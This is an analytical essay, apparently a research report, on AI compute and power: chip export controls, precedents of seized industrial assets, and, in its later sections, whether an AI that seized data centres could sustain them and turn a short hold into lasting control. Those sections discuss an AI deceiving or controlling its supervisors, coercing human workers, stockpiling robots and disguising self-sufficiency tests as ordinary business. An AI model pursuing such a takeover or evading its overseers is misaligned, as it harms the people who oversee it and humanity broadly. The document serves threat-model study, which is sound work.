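But even a developer that does well with few chips could do better with more. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Distilling leading developers' models may help Chinese developers keep up, but they would still need chips to run millions of copies, however good the model is.

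Two rough comparisons suggest that without the controls China might have had about a fifth of the world's compute, roughly twice its actual share. Nvidia said in 2023 that China and other restricted markets had provided 20 to 25 per cent of its data centre revenue before new rules took effect. Phenomenal World puts expected Chinese spending on AI in 2025 at $98 billion, against $320 billion for four American companies, which gives China 23 per cent of the combined total. Both figures cover more than AI chips in China, and the second leaves out the rest of the world.

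Some of the gap has other causes. Phenomenal World reports that many new Chinese data centres were underused in 2025 and that Xi wanted to cool investment. In summer 2025 the United States allowed Nvidia to resume sales of the H20, a weaker chip designed for China, but Chinese officials first told developers not to buy it and later banned purchases of all Nvidia chips. Beijing would hardly have done this if it were desperate for computing power. It seems to have accepted less for a while to guarantee customers for Huawei.

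This is the best evidence that the controls have sped up China's own chip industry. China was subsidising chipmakers long before 2022, with limited success, partly because Chinese technology companies preferred to buy from Nvidia. The controls, and then Beijing's own ban, forced those companies to use Huawei's chips, report faults in them and write software for them. An embargo can help a domestic supplier in a way subsidies can't, by removing its foreign competitor.

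The export controls have probably cut China's compute in the 2020s and may give it a stronger chip industry in the 2030s. Which effect matters more depends on when the contest over AI is decided. If AI that far surpasses human researchers arrives before 2030, China's future fabs will come too late to make up for the missing chips.

### How many years a refusal stays effective

A refusal to sell EUV machines and leading chips to China looks likely to stay effective into the early 2030s, more than a decade after the Dutch began withholding EUV machines in 2019. Large-scale theft of designs could shorten that period, as could capturing TSMC's machines along with engineers willing to explain them. AI systems that speed up engineering might shorten it too, and China's AI systems are only months behind the best. A country with no chip industry would start decades further behind and might never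 catch up.

The United States would manage better if its suppliers refused it. It has Nvidia's designers, Micron's memory plants, several of the most important equipment makers, and advanced Intel and TSMC fabs in Arizona. It would lack new EUV machines, much of its photoresist and, for now, enough packaging plants. Shortages of chemicals and parts would soon hurt its existing fabs, but it would have most of the world's installed compute on its territory while it built replacements. A plausible guess is that it would need four or five years to build a smaller but largely domestic supply chain.

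A refusal doesn't need to last that long to matter. A holder with half the world's compute would see its share fall to about 8 per cent within two years if all the new chips went to others. Most holders would therefore lose their position after two or three years without deliveries, provided chips were still being made elsewhere.

Political will could run out sooner than that. The American ban on selling H20s to China lasted three months before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, persuaded Trump to drop it. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the much more powerful H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. The ban on EUV machines has lasted seven years, perhaps because ASML had never delivered one to China and so had no existing business to lose. Cutting off occupied fabs in Taiwan would be far more expensive, since ASML would lose its largest customer, and TSMC's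 customers would all ask for exceptions.

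## What happened when other industries were seized?

Nobody has yet seized a leading chip plant or a frontier data centre, so the nearest precedents come from other industries, and their results are mixed. The Dutch government took control of a chipmaker on its own territory and lost the company's main packaging plant. Russia captured a nuclear power station that has generated no electricity since September 2022. But Russian airlines kept several hundred leased foreign aircraft in 2022, and most were still flying years later.

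### Nexperia: seven weeks of government control

Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes more than 110 billion diodes, transistors and other basic chips a year. A Volkswagen contains about 2,000 of them. The company grew out of Philips's chip division, and the Chinese firm Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020. Its plants in Hamburg and Manchester made the wafers, but other plants, mostly in China, cut them up and packaged and tested the chips. Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026) reports that about 70 per cent of shipments came from one plant in Dongguan, in southern China.

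The United States put Wingtech on a trade blacklist in December 2024. On 29 September 2025 it extended such restrictions to any company majority-owned by a blacklisted firm, including Wingtech's subsidiary Nexperia. The Dutch economics ministry took control of Nexperia the next day (van Gerven, 2025, *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia*). It used a 1952 law that, according to Techzine's *Nexperia live blog*, no Dutch government had invoked before.

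The minister, Vincent Karremans, said he had evidence that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving money, production and intellectual property to China. Zhang is also Wingtech's controlling shareholder. Wingtech rejects the accusations. Karremans denied acting under American pressure, but *Netherlands Hands Back Control of Chip Maker Nexperia to Chinese Owner* reports that Washington had warned the Dutch it would blacklist Nexperia unless the Chinese owner left.

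The ministry could block or reverse Nexperia's decisions, but it took no shares and ran no factories. A court went further in early October. At the request of Nexperia's other directors, it suspended Zhang, appointed an independent director and gave an administrator nearly all the votes attached to Wingtech's shares.

None of this gave the Dutch side any hold over Dongguan. On 4 October China banned Nexperia's Chinese units from exporting. Wingtech reportedly told employees there to ignore orders from the Netherlands, and the local managers began selling within China for yuan. Nexperia (2026) accuses them of refusing to pay other parts of the group, opening unauthorised bank accounts and misappropriating company seals. (In China a company's seal works much like a signature, so whoever has it can sign contracts.)

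Nexperia's headquarters stopped sending wafers to Dongguan on 26 October because of unpaid bills. According to Nexperia, it kept selling some wafers directly to customers, and these sales kept part of the supply moving. Honda cut production at a plant in Canada, and some European carmakers had only a few days' worth of chips left.

The truce between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping on 30 October suspended the American ownership rule and eased the crisis. China began to exempt some exports, and on 19 November the Dutch suspended their order, ending seven weeks of government control. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, notes that they kept the right to reinstate the order. Wingtech still didn't get the company back, because the court's measures stayed in force. In February 2026 the court ordered an investigation into Nexperia's management and left those measures in place, as CMS's *Europe's chip crisis*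 (2026) explains.

### What each side ended up with

By late 2026 there were in effect two Nexperias:

| | Headquarters, run by court-appointed officials | Chinese units, run by Wingtech |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | Its own plants in Hamburg and Manchester | Bought from Chinese manufacturers |
| Packaging and testing | Malaysia, the Philippines and outside partners | Dongguan and Wuxi |
| Ownership | Wingtech owns the shares but can't vote most of them | Formally part of the Dutch company |

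In December 2025 the Chinese units told customers that they had enough Chinese wafers for all of 2026. That seems to have been optimistic. They made their first small batches on 12-inch Chinese wafers in March, and Yicai Global reports that they did not reach "risk production", an early stage in which a factory makes chips before fully proving the process, until July and August.

China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, reports in *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (2026) that Nexperia's Chinese units delivered over 40 billion chips in eleven months. If Dongguan once shipped 70 per cent of 110 billion chips a year, that is a little more than half of the about 70 billion it would normally have delivered in that time. Wafers already in stock helped at first.

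The units may well recover the rest. Their chief expects the three main product lines to use an entirely Chinese supply chain by the end of 2026. The Dutch embargo pushed the units to adopt a newer process than their parent uses in Europe. A 12-inch wafer yields more than twice as many chips as the 8-inch wafers the company used before, and the units have cut some prices.

The headquarters had the opposite problem, with wafers but too few places to package them. Evertiq's *Nexperia grows revenue for another quarter without its Chinese units* (2026) reports that by October it had installed packaging capacity for about 55 billion chips a year and had signed up India's Tata Electronics as a partner. Its third-quarter revenue was $389 million, about three-quarters of the undivided company's quarterly average in 2024. Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of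 Chinese units* (2026) reports that the split caused losses of more than half a year's revenue in the 2025 accounts.

Wingtech has suffered too. Its revenue fell 93 per cent in the first nine months of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026), and its shares lost over 70 per cent of their value during the year.

Both sides have gone to court at home. In August a Dongguan court froze 2.1 billion yuan (about $315 million) of assets belonging to Nexperia and a sister company. Nexperia is suing Wingtech for $2 billion in the Netherlands, where a court has also protected Nexperia's intellectual property within the EU, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026). On 11 November the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech not to obstruct Nexperia. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026)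 reports that Wingtech could be fined up to €300 million but considers the ruling void in China.

Nexperia's split may not be permanent. Stefan Tilger, its interim chief executive, said in November that the Dutch and Chinese halves could reunite, or that the Dutch company might take a stake in the Chinese business, according to TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026).

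The Dutch intervention at Nexperia probably kept some know-how and production in Europe, which was its stated purpose, but it was less successful as a takeover. A year later, nobody at the Nijmegen headquarters could direct the plant in Dongguan, even though the Dutch government had acted lawfully, with a court's backing and a cooperative workforce at home. An American government that took over Nvidia would have just as little authority over TSMC.

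Within about a year, each half of Nexperia had replaced much of what it lost. They could do this because basic chips, unlike AI processors, are an old technology with many suppliers.

### The nuclear plant that generates nothing

Russia has held the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, Europe's largest, since March 2022. Its six reactors supplied about a fifth of Ukraine's electricity before the war.

The plant has been idle for more than four years, even though Russia was well placed to run it. The reactors are a Soviet design, and the Russian state company Rosatom builds and operates the same type at home. It can supply fuel, spare parts and trained operators without Western help.

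The Zaporizhzhia plant is vulnerable to power cuts because nuclear fuel stays hot after a reactor shuts down, and the cooling pumps need electricity from outside. World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) reports that the plant lost that supply in late November 2026 for the 28th time since the invasion, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was trying to arrange a ninth local ceasefire so that crews could repair a line. The Russian news outlet RBC (2026) reports that power returned on the evening of 5 December.

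An earlier failure began on 20 August and lasted for weeks. On 29 August the plant had enough diesel for about ten days, according to RBC-Ukraine's *IAEA warns Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant could face total blackout in 10 days*. By 7 September it had cut back to two running generators to save fuel, as Katola (2026) reports in *Russia burns occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant's last-resort generators as everyday power*.

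The plant is also short of water. An explosion destroyed the Kakhovka dam in June 2023 and drained the reservoir that fed the plant's cooling pond. Wells now provide enough water to cool the six reactors while they are shut down, but far too little to run all six.

The plant has also lost most of its workers, who numbered about 11,500 before the war. Many fled, and in early 2024 the Russian operator barred those who refused to sign contracts with it. The IAEA then put the workforce at about 4,500. Rosatom has brought in people from Russian plants. That may be enough to look after cold reactors, but it's less clear whether it would be enough to run them.

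In September 2026 Rosatom's head, Alexei Likhachev, told RIA Novosti that the company would begin its plan to restart the plant once the military risks were gone. Peace could therefore allow the plant to run again, so the plant is better evidence of what happens while fighting continues nearby than of what an occupier can do after winning a war. Russia has gained no electricity from the plant, but holding it still has some value because it denies Ukraine a great deal of power.

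### The aircraft that kept flying

Western sanctions forced aircraft leasing companies to end their Russian contracts by 28 March 2022. Russian airlines kept about 400 of the leased planes, worth roughly $10 billion, and a new Russian law let them register the planes at home without the owners' consent. Airbus and Boeing stopped supplying parts and technical support. Many Western observers expected airlines to start stripping planes for parts within months and the fleet to shrink quickly after that.

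Reuters reported in August 2022 that Aeroflot was stripping parts from a nearly new Airbus A350. But air travel in Russia did not collapse. Russian airlines carried about 111 million passengers in 2021, 95 million in 2022 and nearly 112 million in 2024, most of them on Western aircraft.

Smuggling explains much of this. Reuters found customs records showing that at least $1.2 billion in aircraft parts reached Russian airlines between May 2022 and June 2023, through middlemen in countries such as Tajikistan, Turkey, China and the United Arab Emirates. Thousands of aircraft of the same types fly worldwide, so many dealers sell parts for them. Aeroflot also sent an Airbus A330 for repairs to Iran, where engineers had decades of practice maintaining Western planes under sanctions. Russian mechanics already knew the aircraft, and nobody had to force them to work.

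The newest planes have done worst. Many of Russia's Airbus A320neo and A321neo planes have Pratt & Whitney engines, which need specialised overhauls that few workshops in the world can do. By October 2024 airlines had grounded about half of the 66 A320neo and A321neo planes in Russia, according to the Russian newspaper Izvestia. Older models with simpler engines kept flying.

Russia has also failed to replace the fleet. It planned to build hundreds of airliners without foreign parts by 2030, but its factories delivered almost none through 2025, leaving airlines to use up the planes they already had.

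Airlines couldn't fly the seized planes to many countries, because the owners might have had them impounded. In 2023 Russia began to pay leasing companies for some of the aircraft, including $645 million to the Irish company AerCap for 17 of them.

This is the best evidence that sophisticated machines can keep working well after the maker withdraws its help. An airliner has far more moving parts than a data centre and much stricter safety requirements, so anyone who expects a captured data centre to fail within months would need to explain why it would do worse.

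### Does conquest pay?

Political scientists have long argued about whether invaders can profit from advanced economies. Norman Angell, a British journalist, claimed in *The Great Illusion* (1910) that they could not, because modern wealth rests on credit and trade, which an invasion would wreck.

Peter Liberman disputes this in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), using evidence from several occupations, including Nazi Germany's occupation of Western Europe and the Soviet Union's of Eastern Europe. Liberman argues that a ruthless occupier can take a great deal from an industrial society, because such a society produces far more than its people need to survive. Its railways, banks, police and government records also make it easier to control. Although everyone might gain if the whole population resisted, each person has a strong reason to let others take the risk.

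Occupied France is the most striking example. The economists Filippo Occhino, Kim Oosterlinck and Eugene White later estimated that French payments to Germany were more than a third of France's output in 1941 and about half in 1943. French officials, police and companies did most of the work of collecting and producing what Germany took.

Liberman also examines a case where the population did resist. French and Belgian troops occupied Germany's Ruhr in January 1923 to take coal that Germany owed as reparations. Miners and railwaymen refused to work for them, and the German government paid their wages by printing money. At first the occupiers got very little coal. But the strike pay helped destroy the German currency, the government gave up in September, and France then made a profit.

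Stephen Brooks, in *Producing Security* (2005), replies that economies have changed since then. Multinational companies now spread the stages of production over many countries, so the conqueror of one country gets only some of those stages. The most advanced industries also depend on skilled people and new ideas. An occupier who restricts travel and communication to prevent resistance will stifle those industries, and foreign investors will leave. Brooks applies this argument only to the most advanced economies and accepts that an oil field may still be worth conquering.

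Brooks's evidence is indirect because nobody had recently conquered a rich, globalised economy. The book relies instead on data about how companies organise production and on the Soviet bloc, where high-technology industries fell far behind the West's. But central planning might have held those industries back even without an empire.

Engineers can still invent under coercion. Andrei Tupolev designed the Tu-2, one of the best Soviet bombers of the Second World War, as a prisoner of Stalin's police. But he was working for his own country, which was soon under invasion. French aircraft workers had no such motive when they built planes for the Luftwaffe, and their factories produced mostly transports, trainers and light aircraft, with hardly any modern fighters.

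Much of the disagreement between Liberman and Brooks can be resolved by asking how long the occupier needs the gains to last. In Liberman's account, Germany took enormous amounts from France in four years, partly by running down its stock of machines and buildings. Brooks focuses more on whether a conquered industry would stay at the technological frontier. Liberman's account offers some support for the idea that an occupier could benefit from running captured AI chips for two years, but Brooks's concern applies if the occupier wants to keep making better chips.

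The Nexperia case, which neither book could cover, partly supports Brooks, because the Dutch government tried to take control of the whole company and got only part of it. But both parts quickly found new partners, which suggests that a broken supply chain can be less of an obstacle than Brooks implies, at least in a mature industry.

### Where AI infrastructure fits

| Case | Outside inputs | Staff | Technical change | Holder's other suppliers | Result |
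|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nexperia's Chinese units | Wafers | Cooperative | Slow | Chinese wafer makers | Over half of normal shipments in the first 11 months |
| Nexperia's headquarters | Packaging | Cooperative outside China | Slow | Asian packaging plants | Three-quarters of former revenue after a year |
| Zaporizhzhia | Electricity and water | Mostly gone | Slow | Rosatom, but not for power lines or water | No electricity |
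| Aircraft in Russia | Parts and engine overhauls | Cooperative | Slow | Dealers in third countries | Passenger numbers recovered within three years |
| Occupied France | Fuel and raw materials | Mostly compliant | Fast only in weapons | Germany's own industry | Payments of about half of output in 1943 |

A captured fab needs more from outside than any asset in the table, while a data centre, like the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, depends mainly on a power line that an enemy can cut. Zaporizhzhia shows that expertise in the main technology doesn't help a holder who can't protect the power lines and the water supply. This danger is greatest near a front, and a home government whose data centres are far from any fighting would hardly face it.

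An occupier could probably keep a data centre in repair by using other suppliers, because servers, switches and Nvidia's chips circulate through dealers in many countries, much as aircraft parts do. EUV machines are not traded this way, so the occupier of a fab would find no equivalent of the Turkish parts dealer.

Staff cooperation depends mostly on who takes control. Nexperia's European employees kept working under court-appointed managers, and most employees of an American cloud company would probably do the same after a lawful takeover. A foreign occupier would probably lose many of them, as Russia did at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. AI researchers may be even harder to keep than nuclear engineers, since they rarely live near the machines and their skills are in demand elsewhere.

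The precedents are least helpful on the pace of technical change. Russia could keep relying on ageing airliners because one built in 2015 is still nearly as useful as a new one. Manufacturers expect the world's airliner fleet to grow about 3 per cent a year, and at that rate it would take 31 years to grow 2.5-fold. The world's AI compute has recently been growing that much each year. An occupier could keep every captured chip running and still have a small, outdated stock by the third year.

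## Could an AI system that seized its infrastructure keep it running?

An AI system that took over a data centre would need people or robots to repair it, whereas an army that captured one could send its own people.

### What would fail first

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses this dependence to dispute a common scenario in which a superintelligent AI kills everyone at once. Because people run the power stations, make the spare parts and build the chips, an AI that killed them all would probably doom itself too.

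The power would fail first. Without people to run it, the grid would probably fail within days, and backup diesel would last a typical data centre only a few days more. A site with its own solar panels could run until a leak or a broken switch stopped it. The chips would last longest. AI Impacts puts their lifespan at five to seven years, but at failure rates of 3 to 9 per cent a year, half of them would still work after 7 to 23 years.

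An AI that lost people's cooperation without killing them would face a more immediate threat, because they could cut off its power within hours.

Michael Vermeer of the think tank RAND argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that an AI trying to wipe out humanity would have to keep operating without human support, because society would begin to collapse before it had finished.

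AI Impacts argues that an AI could try to learn all the necessary skills beforehand but would have to test them to be sure, and that people would notice it making its own chips far more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. AI Impacts acknowledges that this argument assumes the AI cares about surviving. An AI that didn't care, or that overestimated its own abilities, might attack anyway.

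### What self-sufficient AI would need

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models, proposed self-sufficiency as a milestone for forecasters. Cotra defines it as a set of AI systems, together with their physical infrastructure, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human dropped dead. That takes a great deal of industry:

| Task | What the AI systems would have to run |
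|---|---|
| Keep existing chips working | Power supplies, cooling, buildings, and robots to repair them |
| Make more chips | Mines for very pure quartz, wafer plants, fabs and lithography machines |
| Install the new chips | Construction of data centres and power stations |
| Replace worn-out robots | Mines and factories for their motors, gears and batteries |
| Survive for the long term | New sources of materials, and protection against pollution and geomagnetic storms |

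At first, more efficient software could let the AI systems run more copies of themselves on the same chips. Cotra expects these gains to run out eventually, and further growth would then require more hardware.

Even if AI could run every power station, it might not have robots in the right places if people still ran the stations and were suddenly lost. Cotra doubts that this gap between ability and deployment would last long, since companies would rush to automate once the technology worked.

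Even a self-sufficient AI might be a weak competitor at first. A later post in Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, defines "adequacy" as the point at which machines can just barely keep an industry going alone, though removing the people would still cause a catastrophic drop in output. "Supremacy" comes much later, when output would rise if the people left. An AI that had only reached adequacy in chip production could survive without humans, but a rival that combined AI with millions of skilled workers would outgrow it.

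### Ten years or fifty?

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten. She debated this in Asterisk magazine's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. Lee thinks there is less than a 10 per cent chance of it within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

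Lee's scepticism comes from reporting on robots. Six years before the debate, he saw Starship's delivery robots, boxes on wheels that carry lunch around a university campus. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but most places still don't have its robots. The machines needed no breakthrough, so Lee suspects that repairs, human support and thin profits held them back.

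Cotra, by contrast, published an article in March admitting that she had underestimated AI's capabilities again, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* (2026). This makes her more credible on how soon AI could control a capable robot, but not much more credible on how soon factories could build enough of them.

### Hands and repairs

Lee sees two physical obstacles. Robots can dance, but they struggle to pick up an object without crushing it, because that takes precise force. They also break down, and a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week can't replace a human body, which works for decades and heals its own cuts.

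The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum, is even more pessimistic about robot hands. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that the billions investors are spending on training will not make today's humanoid robots dexterous. A human hand has about 17,000 light-touch receptors, according to Fortune (2025), and robots have no comparable sensors for collecting training data.

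Cotra thinks that robots are limited more by their brains than by their bodies. Self-driving cars offer some support for this, since they use radar and lasers to make up for cameras that are worse than the human eye. Robots also may not need hands as good as a human's for most jobs. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do most tasks, though the world's machines might need bigger knobs first.

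Repair seems the harder problem for an AI on its own. AgiBot, the largest maker of humanoid robots, told the Global Times in October 2026 that long-term maintenance is an entirely separate challenge from building a working prototype. People currently do that maintenance. Without them, every fault that other robots couldn't fix would permanently shrink the robot workforce.

### How many robots, and how soon?

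Production of humanoid robots is growing quickly from a tiny base. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months. In August, Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) predicted shipments of more than 50,000 for 2026, which would mean doubling about every seven months. Shipments had passed 38,000 by the end of September, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026).

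Counts of humanoid robot shipments differ widely. In *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, Liao (2026) quotes the head of a Chinese industry body as saying that China alone shipped over 40,000 in the first half of the year. Counterpoint counted 22,000 worldwide. The industry body may be including more kinds of machine.

Few of these robots do the work an AI would need. Counterpoint found that over 60 per cent of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went into entertainment, data collection and research, while 13 per cent went into manufacturing and 5 per cent into logistics. Factories and warehouses therefore received about 4,000 robots in six months. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, quotes an assessment that humanoids in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans".

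Denain and Rivière ask what would happen if robots suddenly became useful for most manual work at the end of 2027. They consider output of 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. The main bottleneck is precision gears, as the world's current output would supply only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Without assuming such a leap, the market research firm IDC (2026) forecasts shipments of just over 510,000 in 2030.

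How many robots an AI could keep in service depends as much on their working life as on output. If production stays constant, the fleet eventually levels off at annual output multiplied by the average life of a robot:

| Humanoids built each year | Fleet if each lasts 1 year | 3 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510,000 | 0.5 million | 1.5 million | 5 million |
| 3 million | 3 million | 9 million | 30 million |
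| 10 million | 10 million | 30 million | 100 million |

Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people now do the work that sustains the world's AI systems. A fleet of 30 million robots could exist in the 2030s if production went very well and the robots lasted for years. Cotra's forecast is therefore physically possible, but robots would have to become much more capable within the next few years, and their production would then have to grow as American industrial production did in the Second World War. Specialised machines could do part of the work, so fewer humanoids would be needed.

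An AI would also need people to build the robots that replaced people. By Denain and Rivière's estimate, making 10 million humanoids a year would take roughly 40,000 construction workers and between 40,000 and 120,000 factory staff. Almost all humanoid production is in China, so an AI that had seized American data centres would have to buy robots from abroad or build factories at home, which usually takes two years or more. (The study assumes that humans manage everything. Robots that built other robots could speed things up after the first few million.)

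### Know-how that nobody has written down

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because so much of the knowledge is in engineers' heads. An AI would face the same problem in chipmaking and in other fields.

Cotra has two answers. Companies will train AI on this knowledge while the engineers are still around, because automating their work is profitable. AI may also become so good at learning that it can start an unfamiliar job badly and improve by trial and error.

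Cotra's first answer is convincing for chip plants, where demand is enormous and trained staff are scarce. It is weaker for the thousands of ordinary products further up the supply chain, such as valves and pump seals, whose production nobody has a special reason to automate. For those products, she relies on general-purpose robots. Trial and error is also slow for advanced chips, because each batch takes three months.

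### How many people would still be needed?

Complete self-sufficiency may be the wrong threshold to worry about. Cotra asks whether a few thousand people could look after millions of robots by doing the odd jobs left over. Lee says no, because he expects people to still do the last 1 to 5 per cent of many jobs, and those people can't all live in one place. If a mine in Chile needs a human for one task, for example, someone has to be there.

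Suppose 20 million people do the work now. If machines took over 99 per cent of it, 200,000 people would remain. At 99.9 per cent there would be 20,000, and at 99.99 per cent there would be 2,000. This assumes the remaining jobs can be combined into full-time work, which is doubtful given Lee's point about distance.

These people wouldn't necessarily need any expertise. Cotra describes unskilled workers wearing head-mounted cameras and following an AI's instructions through earpieces. Lee agrees that an AI could run a society this way a decade or more before robots could replace everyone, if people put up with it. He thinks it would take tens of millions of people.

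### Paid, persuaded or forced

Tens of millions of people are already paid to keep this infrastructure running. An AI that seized it might only have to make sure they had no reason to stop. Electricity companies supply customers who pay, and technicians replace servers when they receive a work order, without having to know who is behind the payment or the order.

AI Impacts considers it much harder for an AI to enslave or persuade everyone with the relevant skills than to win over a small, selected group, because people with those skills are spread around the world. That is right for an AI in open revolt, which would have to overcome the loyalties of engineers in Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan. But an AI acting through a legitimate company would need to deceive or control only the few people who supervise it and sign its contracts, because TSMC would keep delivering to the same legal customer.

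Open coercion would work less well for an AI without soldiers or robots than for an occupying army, because the AI would need some humans to threaten the others. A human faction with loyal AI would at least have its own people to do this.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a similar answer in *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI could use human infrastructure until it had developed something better, for example by using existing robots to build better robot factories, or existing laboratories to develop its own biotechnology.

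This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an AI must build its own supply chain before it can take power. It is less convincing about how the AI would get from borrowed infrastructure to its own. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to find that step fairly easy, since humans built an industrial civilisation from nothing. But humans took thousands of years, and no one knows how far intelligence could replace the necessary experiments.

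Cotra takes seriously the possibility of a shortcut in which very capable AI directs laboratory work to create tiny self-replicating machines, perhaps partly biological. Bacteria show that such things can exist. Lee replies that people have long built aeroplanes but are nowhere near building a bird that can land on a branch, and he thinks this kind of technology could take decades to develop.

### Starting again from scrap

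An AI might not need a supply chain at first. In a hypothetical case, everyone has died and one AI as capable as a brilliant human survives on a single chip, with a solar panel and two robots that it operates remotely. The AI can run another copy of itself with each chip and panel the robots salvage, and the robots can build more robots from scrap to do more of the work. The AI could take decades to relearn chipmaking, perhaps with methods that are simpler than EUV lithography but too slow for any human company.

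If the grid failed within days, large data centres would stop, but a small group of machines with its own solar panels could keep running. Sixteen H100s, enough to run a model with a trillion weights, draw about 20 kilowatts. A typical panel averages perhaps 80 watts over a sunny year, so about 250 panels and some batteries could power them. Chips would not run out soon either, because millions would be left in the data centres that had shut down.

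Robots are the main weakness, because their numbers can grow only if each one adds, on average, more than one working robot before it wears out. If the average is even slightly below one, the workforce eventually shrinks to nothing, however many chips and solar panels are left. Today's humanoid robots, which depend on human technicians and factory-made gears, are probably far from that level. An AI that had stockpiled a few thousand sturdy robots and a warehouse of parts beforehand would have a much better chance of keeping its infrastructure running.

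Even then, the salvage argument applies only once nobody is left to interfere. While people are alive, they can unplug the panels, and a few hundred copies of an AI on scavenged chips would face opponents running millions of copies. The few hundred might outlast humanity, but they could not keep control of frontier AI against human opposition.

### When people keep the machines running

With today's robots, an AI that turned against everyone at once almost certainly could not run, repair and expand the infrastructure it had seized, because that work still depends on people. An AI that planned ahead would therefore have strong reason to keep people alive and working. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could firmly control the world while still relying on humans for important physical tasks.

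The workers could then stop the AI only by refusing to work. To do so, they would have to know that it had taken control, agree to act together and accept the consequences. Like people under occupation, each worker would be tempted to let others take the risk.

The need for human labour only delays an AI that can wait, and companies are already trying to shorten that delay. AI Impacts expects people to notice an AI testing whether it can make its own chips. But if chipmakers automated their plants to save money, those tests would look like ordinary business, so the AI would not need to hide them.

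Cotra would like someone to map the whole AI supply chain and track how many people it still needs. If the number fell from millions to a few thousand, an AI could then keep its machines running with a small group of willing or coerced helpers, even if everyone else refused to help.

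## Could a short hold be turned into lasting power?

The case that a short seizure can't bring lasting control of AI has four premises:

1. Captured hardware soon loses its importance. Some chips fail, and a holder of half the world's compute would have 8 per cent or less after two years if others got all the new chips.
2. Renewing the hardware takes outsiders, since no country makes advanced AI chips alone.
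3. The outsiders will refuse to help, and together they can outbuild the holder.
4. The holder can't turn its lead into something lasting before the lead disappears.

The first three arguments look sound for most holders, although few suppliers could risk cutting off a lawful American government. But these arguments show only that the lead would be short. Someone who had the most compute for a year might use it to gain something that doesn't depend on compute, such as command of an army, and it would then matter much less that the chips were going out of date.

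A holder might try to develop far better AI, take over a government, force suppliers to keep delivering, or hold its rivals back.

### AI that improves AI

Developing better AI could be the quickest of these routes to lasting power, because it needs no new equipment. Suppose AI systems can do all the work of AI researchers. When they find a better algorithm, the same chips can run more of these systems, or smarter ones, which then look for the next algorithm. If this cycle keeps speeding up, it becomes a software intelligence explosion.

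Better AI does more research, but each new improvement is harder to find than the last. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) compares the two effects using *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. On fixed hardware, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before, so progress speeds up if *r* is above one and slows if it is below.

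The table applies this to two projects that start with the same software. The holder has a fixed stock of chips. The rival starts with a fifth as much compute, but its stock grows 3.3-fold a year. Research effort is proportional to compute multiplied by software efficiency, and the holder's first doubling takes a month.

| *r* | Each doubling on fixed hardware | Holder's time to a thousandfold improvement | Rival's time |
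|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer than the last | 53 months | 33 months |
| 1 | As long as the last | 10 months | 18 months |
| 1.5 | 21% shorter than the last | 4 months | 12 months |

If *r* is 1.5, the holder gets there more than seven months before its rival. If *r* is 0.7, the rival gets there 20 months before the holder, because in a long contest new chips matter more than an early start.

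Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that the returns are comfortably high enough for an explosion if a shortage of compute doesn't hold research back. The loop also needs AI that can do nearly every research task. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats these tasks as complements, so the ones only humans can do limit the value of the rest. Better software makes AI researchers cheaper to run and shrinks the share of tasks that need people. A holder whose human researchers had fled would depend heavily on that share falling to zero, however many AI researchers it could run.

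### Does research need ever more chips?

AI research is largely experimental, so researchers need compute to train models and find out whether an idea works. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also counts two other uses of compute, running the AI researchers and training the next model. A holder with a fixed stock of chips has to divide it among all three, so every chip that runs an AI researcher is one fewer for experiments.

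Economists often describe such a trade-off with this formula:

*Y* = (½*K*^*ρ* + ½*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

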